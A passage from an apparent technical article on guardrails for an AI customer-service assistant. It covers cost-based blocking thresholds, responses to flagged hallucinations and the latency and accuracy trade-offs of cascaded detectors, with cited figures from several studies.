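| Withhold the answer | The customer gets nothing, although the answer was right | Claims that could cost someone money |
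| Write the answer again | The customer waits for a second draft and a second check | Errors that the policy can correct |
| Send it to a person | Staff spend time on a correct answer | Rare, expensive or irreversible cases |

A simple rule can set the threshold for blocking. Suppose an answer has probability p of being wrong, a wrong answer costs M if it gets through, and stopping a good answer costs F. Letting the answer through costs p × M on average, while stopping it costs (1 − p) × F. Stopping is cheaper when:

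p > F / (F + M)

If a wrong refund promise costs the shop $60 and a needless refusal costs it $5 for a phone call, the shop should stop any refund answer with more than an 8% chance of being wrong. If a mistake about gift wrapping costs $2, the shop should stop a gift-wrapping answer only when its chance of being wrong is above 71%. The same detector may need different thresholds for different subjects.

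This rule needs a real probability, but a detector's score of 0.7 may not mean a 70% chance of an error. The shop would have to label a sample of its own answers to find out what share are wrong at each score.

HaluGate can treat contradictions as more serious than unsupported additions. It can block the answer, add a warning to the text, put a warning in data that only the application reads, or just record the problem. The shop could block an answer that gives the 30-day deadline but only add a warning to one that promises free gift wrapping.

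Rewriting the answer suits the 30-day error because the model can correct it from the policy. With OpenAI's default judge, a second draft and check would add about 10 seconds. The shop should also limit retries, since the model may keep repeating a mistake from an outdated page.

Having staff review every flagged answer takes a lot of time. If 5% of 10,000 monthly answers are bad, OpenAI's default judge would flag about 2,230. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 110 hours a month, mostly spent on good answers.

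Human review makes more sense before an agent does something it can't easily undo. OpenAI's toolkit can pause an agent before it cancels an order, save its progress, and resume it once someone approves or rejects the cancellation.

### Passing doubtful cases to a slower check

A slow check doesn't have to run on every answer. In a cascade, a cheap first check settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones on. If the first check takes T₁, the second takes T₂ and a share e of the cases go on to the second, the average time is:

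T₁ + e × T₂

If the shop used an 80 ms detector on every answer and sent the least certain 10% to OpenAI's judge, the average check would take about 0.8 seconds instead of 7.1. Customers whose answers went to the judge would still wait more than 7 seconds.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a cascade whose first stage uses probabilities the model already calculated while writing its answer. That stage settled 57.4% of cases, and the whole cascade used about 72% of the resources needed to run every detector. The paper points out that a cascade never uses more resources than running all its detectors. But it can use more than running only the best one.

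*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) measured a cascade that filters prompts before they reach a chatbot. The prompts are in Chinese, and many of the harmless ones are legal questions that contain alarming words. A simple classifier on an ordinary processor handled each prompt first. If its confidence was below 0.70, a 322-million-parameter model on an AI chip made the decision.

| Path | Prompts | Average time |
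| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled by the simple classifier | 123 | 38.9 ms |
| Passed on to the larger model | 7 | 89.5 ms |
| Whole cascade | 130 | 41.6 ms |

The cascade was right on 129 of the 130 prompts, while the simple classifier alone would have been right on 126. With so few prompts, the accuracy gain is uncertain, but the larger model handled only about one prompt in 20.

The cascade may not have saved any time, because the larger model takes only 21.8 ms to process a prompt. That figure seems to exclude the 28.8 ms it took to send a prompt between the two parts of the system. If every prompt needed that step, the larger model alone would take about 51 ms, slightly longer than the cascade, but it would be faster than the cascade if it could receive prompts directly. Either way, the cascade mainly reduces the use of expensive chips.

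A cascade can't correct mistakes that the first check makes with confidence. In Chen's test, the one wrong verdict came from the 123 prompts that never reached the larger model. The threshold for sending prompts to the larger model therefore matters as much as that model's quality.

Combining the scores from the two stages can also cause problems. Rathmayr and colleagues sent their probe only the answers LettuceDetect was uncertain about and used the probe's score for those. Compared with LettuceDetect alone, AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029, but the best possible F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042 because no single threshold worked well for the mixture of scores. Averaging the two scores for every answer worked better, but it requires always running both detectors.

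Another kind of cascade sends everything the first check flags to a second check, to reduce false alarms. In an example from *Agentic Security*, 5% of items are bad, and the first check flags 90% of the bad items and 30% of the good ones, so its precision is 14%. A second, independent check flags 85% of the bad items it receives and 10% of the good ones, which raises precision to 57%. Recall drops from 90% to about 77% because an item has to fail both checks before the guardrail acts.
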